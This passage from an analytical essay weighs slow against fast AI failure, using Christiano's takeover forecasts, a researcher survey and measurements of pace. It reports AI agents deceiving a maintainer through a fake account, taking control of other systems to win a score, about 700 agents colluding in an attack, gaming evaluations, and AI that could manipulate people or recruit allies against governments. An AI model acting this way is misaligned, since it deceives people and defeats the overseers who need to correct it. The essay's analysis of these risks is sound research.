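A slower failure isn't always safer. Clarke points out that if the effects of climate change had appeared faster, governments and companies would have been more likely to act together. With AI, a very fast failure might make the first warning shot fatal, while a very slow one might produce no clear warning shots, or only ones that people ignore. Christiano once expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Clarke guessed that speed does more harm than good, because institutions move slowly even after a warning, but he was very unsure.

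He suggested preparing the response in advance. Researchers could publish clear predictions of what early warning shots would look like and explain why things would get worse afterwards, so that people would recognise the incidents when they came. This advice seems good whether the failure is fast or slow, because reaction time is one of the few parts of the comparison that a society can change without slowing AI down.

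*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for a slow future. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products across the economy. New methods may arrive quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people and organisations can change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a comparable pace, which would give people time to learn how to control it.

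This strongly supports the idea that AI will take a long time to run courts, hospitals and police forces. It supports a slow failure only if the systems that matter are the ones in those institutions. If ability grows much faster than adoption, the most powerful systems will be in the laboratories that built them, and Christiano's first condition won't hold. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ability alone isn't power. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, and they expect people to limit what AI systems are allowed to do. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what a very capable system could do before society had adopted it.

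### The 2021 survey

Sam Clarke, who wrote the analysis of lock-in, worked with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett to survey other researchers about scenarios like Christiano's. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) presents the results.

The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among six explanations. One was the familiar scenario in which a single superintelligent system quickly takes over. Two came from the two halves of Christiano's post. The others were a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse of AI, and anything else.

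The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers. They also gave substantial probability to scenarios that weren't on the list. So specialists took the slow failure seriously in 2020, but they did not agree that it was the main danger.

The survey is poor evidence about speed. Respondents said which kind of catastrophe had happened, not how long it would take, and someone who chose the first half of Christiano's post might have imagined it taking either thirty years or one. The answers are also conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't measure how likely any of these outcomes is. The respondents had chosen to work on these risks, and they replied before much of the AI progress that now matters to the question.

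### Christiano's forecasts in November 2026

Six years later, Christiano gave much more specific numbers in three lectures in Toronto and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said in the interview that he was speaking for himself. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots," and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

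| Outcome | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | About one in three |
| AI takeover | One year | His overall view | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that significantly slow development | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

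The estimates are fairly consistent. If the risk is constant, an even chance over three years is about 21 percent a year, which is "significantly more than 10 percent." If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, his 10 percent takeover risk implies that people have at most about a 70 percent chance of keeping control once superintelligence exists.

In the short term, Christiano fears that automating AI research will make AI ability rise faster and faster, as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors and the successors do it better. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano described AI going from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. Christiano told Patel that there was very little chance of a smooth transition. Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *On Dwarkesh Patel's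 November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016.

It is also close to the case that the 2019 post set aside, in which fast progress confines the basic problems to one laboratory. According to Pace's 2020 summary of the discussion, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it doubles within one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy normally grows by around 3 percent. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first, unless the economy took years to make use of superintelligence, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests it might.

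The ambiguity in claim 5 could be a problem even in a failure that takes weeks, because an AI system could confuse people on purpose. In the 2019 story, people are confused because the figures really do look good. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or company abusing it. Field relates a small precedent that he gave in the lectures. During a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, ran into a human maintainer, and created a second, fake user to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable.

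Christiano's views deserve attention because he wrote the original scenario and has since shifted away from the slow failure it describes, but they are still one person's judgment. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave over a decade for a slow failure to develop. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They agree that even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan.

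### Measurements of pace

In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how quickly its models had been improving before reinforcement learning. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is an equivalent measure, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations.

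*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to falling about 14 percent a year.

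A steep trend across a few recent models could have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks other explanations should be judged against it. If it is right, progress should slow again once the backlog is gone, whereas an acceleration driven by automated research need not end. The next few models should help to show which is happening.

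Other measures leave the same doubt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability around the time models began to reason at length before answering. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in an ongoing series of posts that the larger acceleration is two separate ones. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. If each company has sped up once, for the same reason, there is no sign yet of the compounding that Christiano fears.

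More direct evidence would show how much AI research AI systems can do. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

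The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows how uneven this help is. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents that can sometimes finish a task of several days with guidance therefore still fail more than half of these shorter tasks when they work alone. According to OpenAI, the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

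Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence against the fastest forecasts. He compared the length of task that agents inside two companies complete 80 percent of the time with the length that benchmark trends predict. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and OpenAI's internal figure had grown more slowly since June than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason to distrust dates extrapolated from benchmark trends, but a weaker reason to expect a slow failure, because a success rate that doubles in seven months is fast compared with nearly every repair described so far.

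The measurements are becoming less reliable. In METR's update for the last quarter of 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In June, gaming had already prevented METR from getting a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers need these figures to know when to slow down, so the comparison between ability and correction is becoming harder to make as it becomes more important.

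Developers have begun to discuss slowing down deliberately. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies use loss to set common limits. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The proposal is a sensible attempt to allow more time for correction, but it would turn a useful measure into a target, and a company could keep gaining ability without breaking the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

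Christiano wants a slowdown before anyone knows whether it is necessary. He thinks "our brakes are not good enough," and that developers should stop training larger models until they have better brakes. He told Patel that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find the solution while they are improving. This is the optimistic case in Shulman's argument, and it has the same difficulty that SoerenMind noticed.

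### The conditions at the end of 2026

A slow failure needs all five conditions, so the weakest one matters most. At present that is the comparison between ability and correction.

| Condition | Verdict | Evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many institutions use AI before one system dominates | Uncertain | Adoption is gradual, but Christiano fears a system that becomes superhuman before society has adopted it | Evidence that a system confined to a laboratory can, or can't, gain power outside it |
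| People penalise obvious harms | Mostly holds | OpenAI withdrew a flattering model within days, but missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening | Serious harms that continue after people know about them |
| Systems pursue a proxy and not influence | Holds so far, with exceptions | The agents in July mainly wanted a score, but took control of other systems to get it | Agents that keep or hide their access after the score is settled |
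| Failures are recoverable and separate | Recoverable so far, but not always separate | People stopped the July attack, in which about 700 agents had joined together | A failure that spreads across several developers' systems or that nobody can switch off |
| Ability grows slowly compared with correction | Doubtful | Pretraining loss is falling about seven times as fast as before, while many repairs take months or years | A return to the old rate, an enforceable limit on development, or much faster repairs that outsiders can check |
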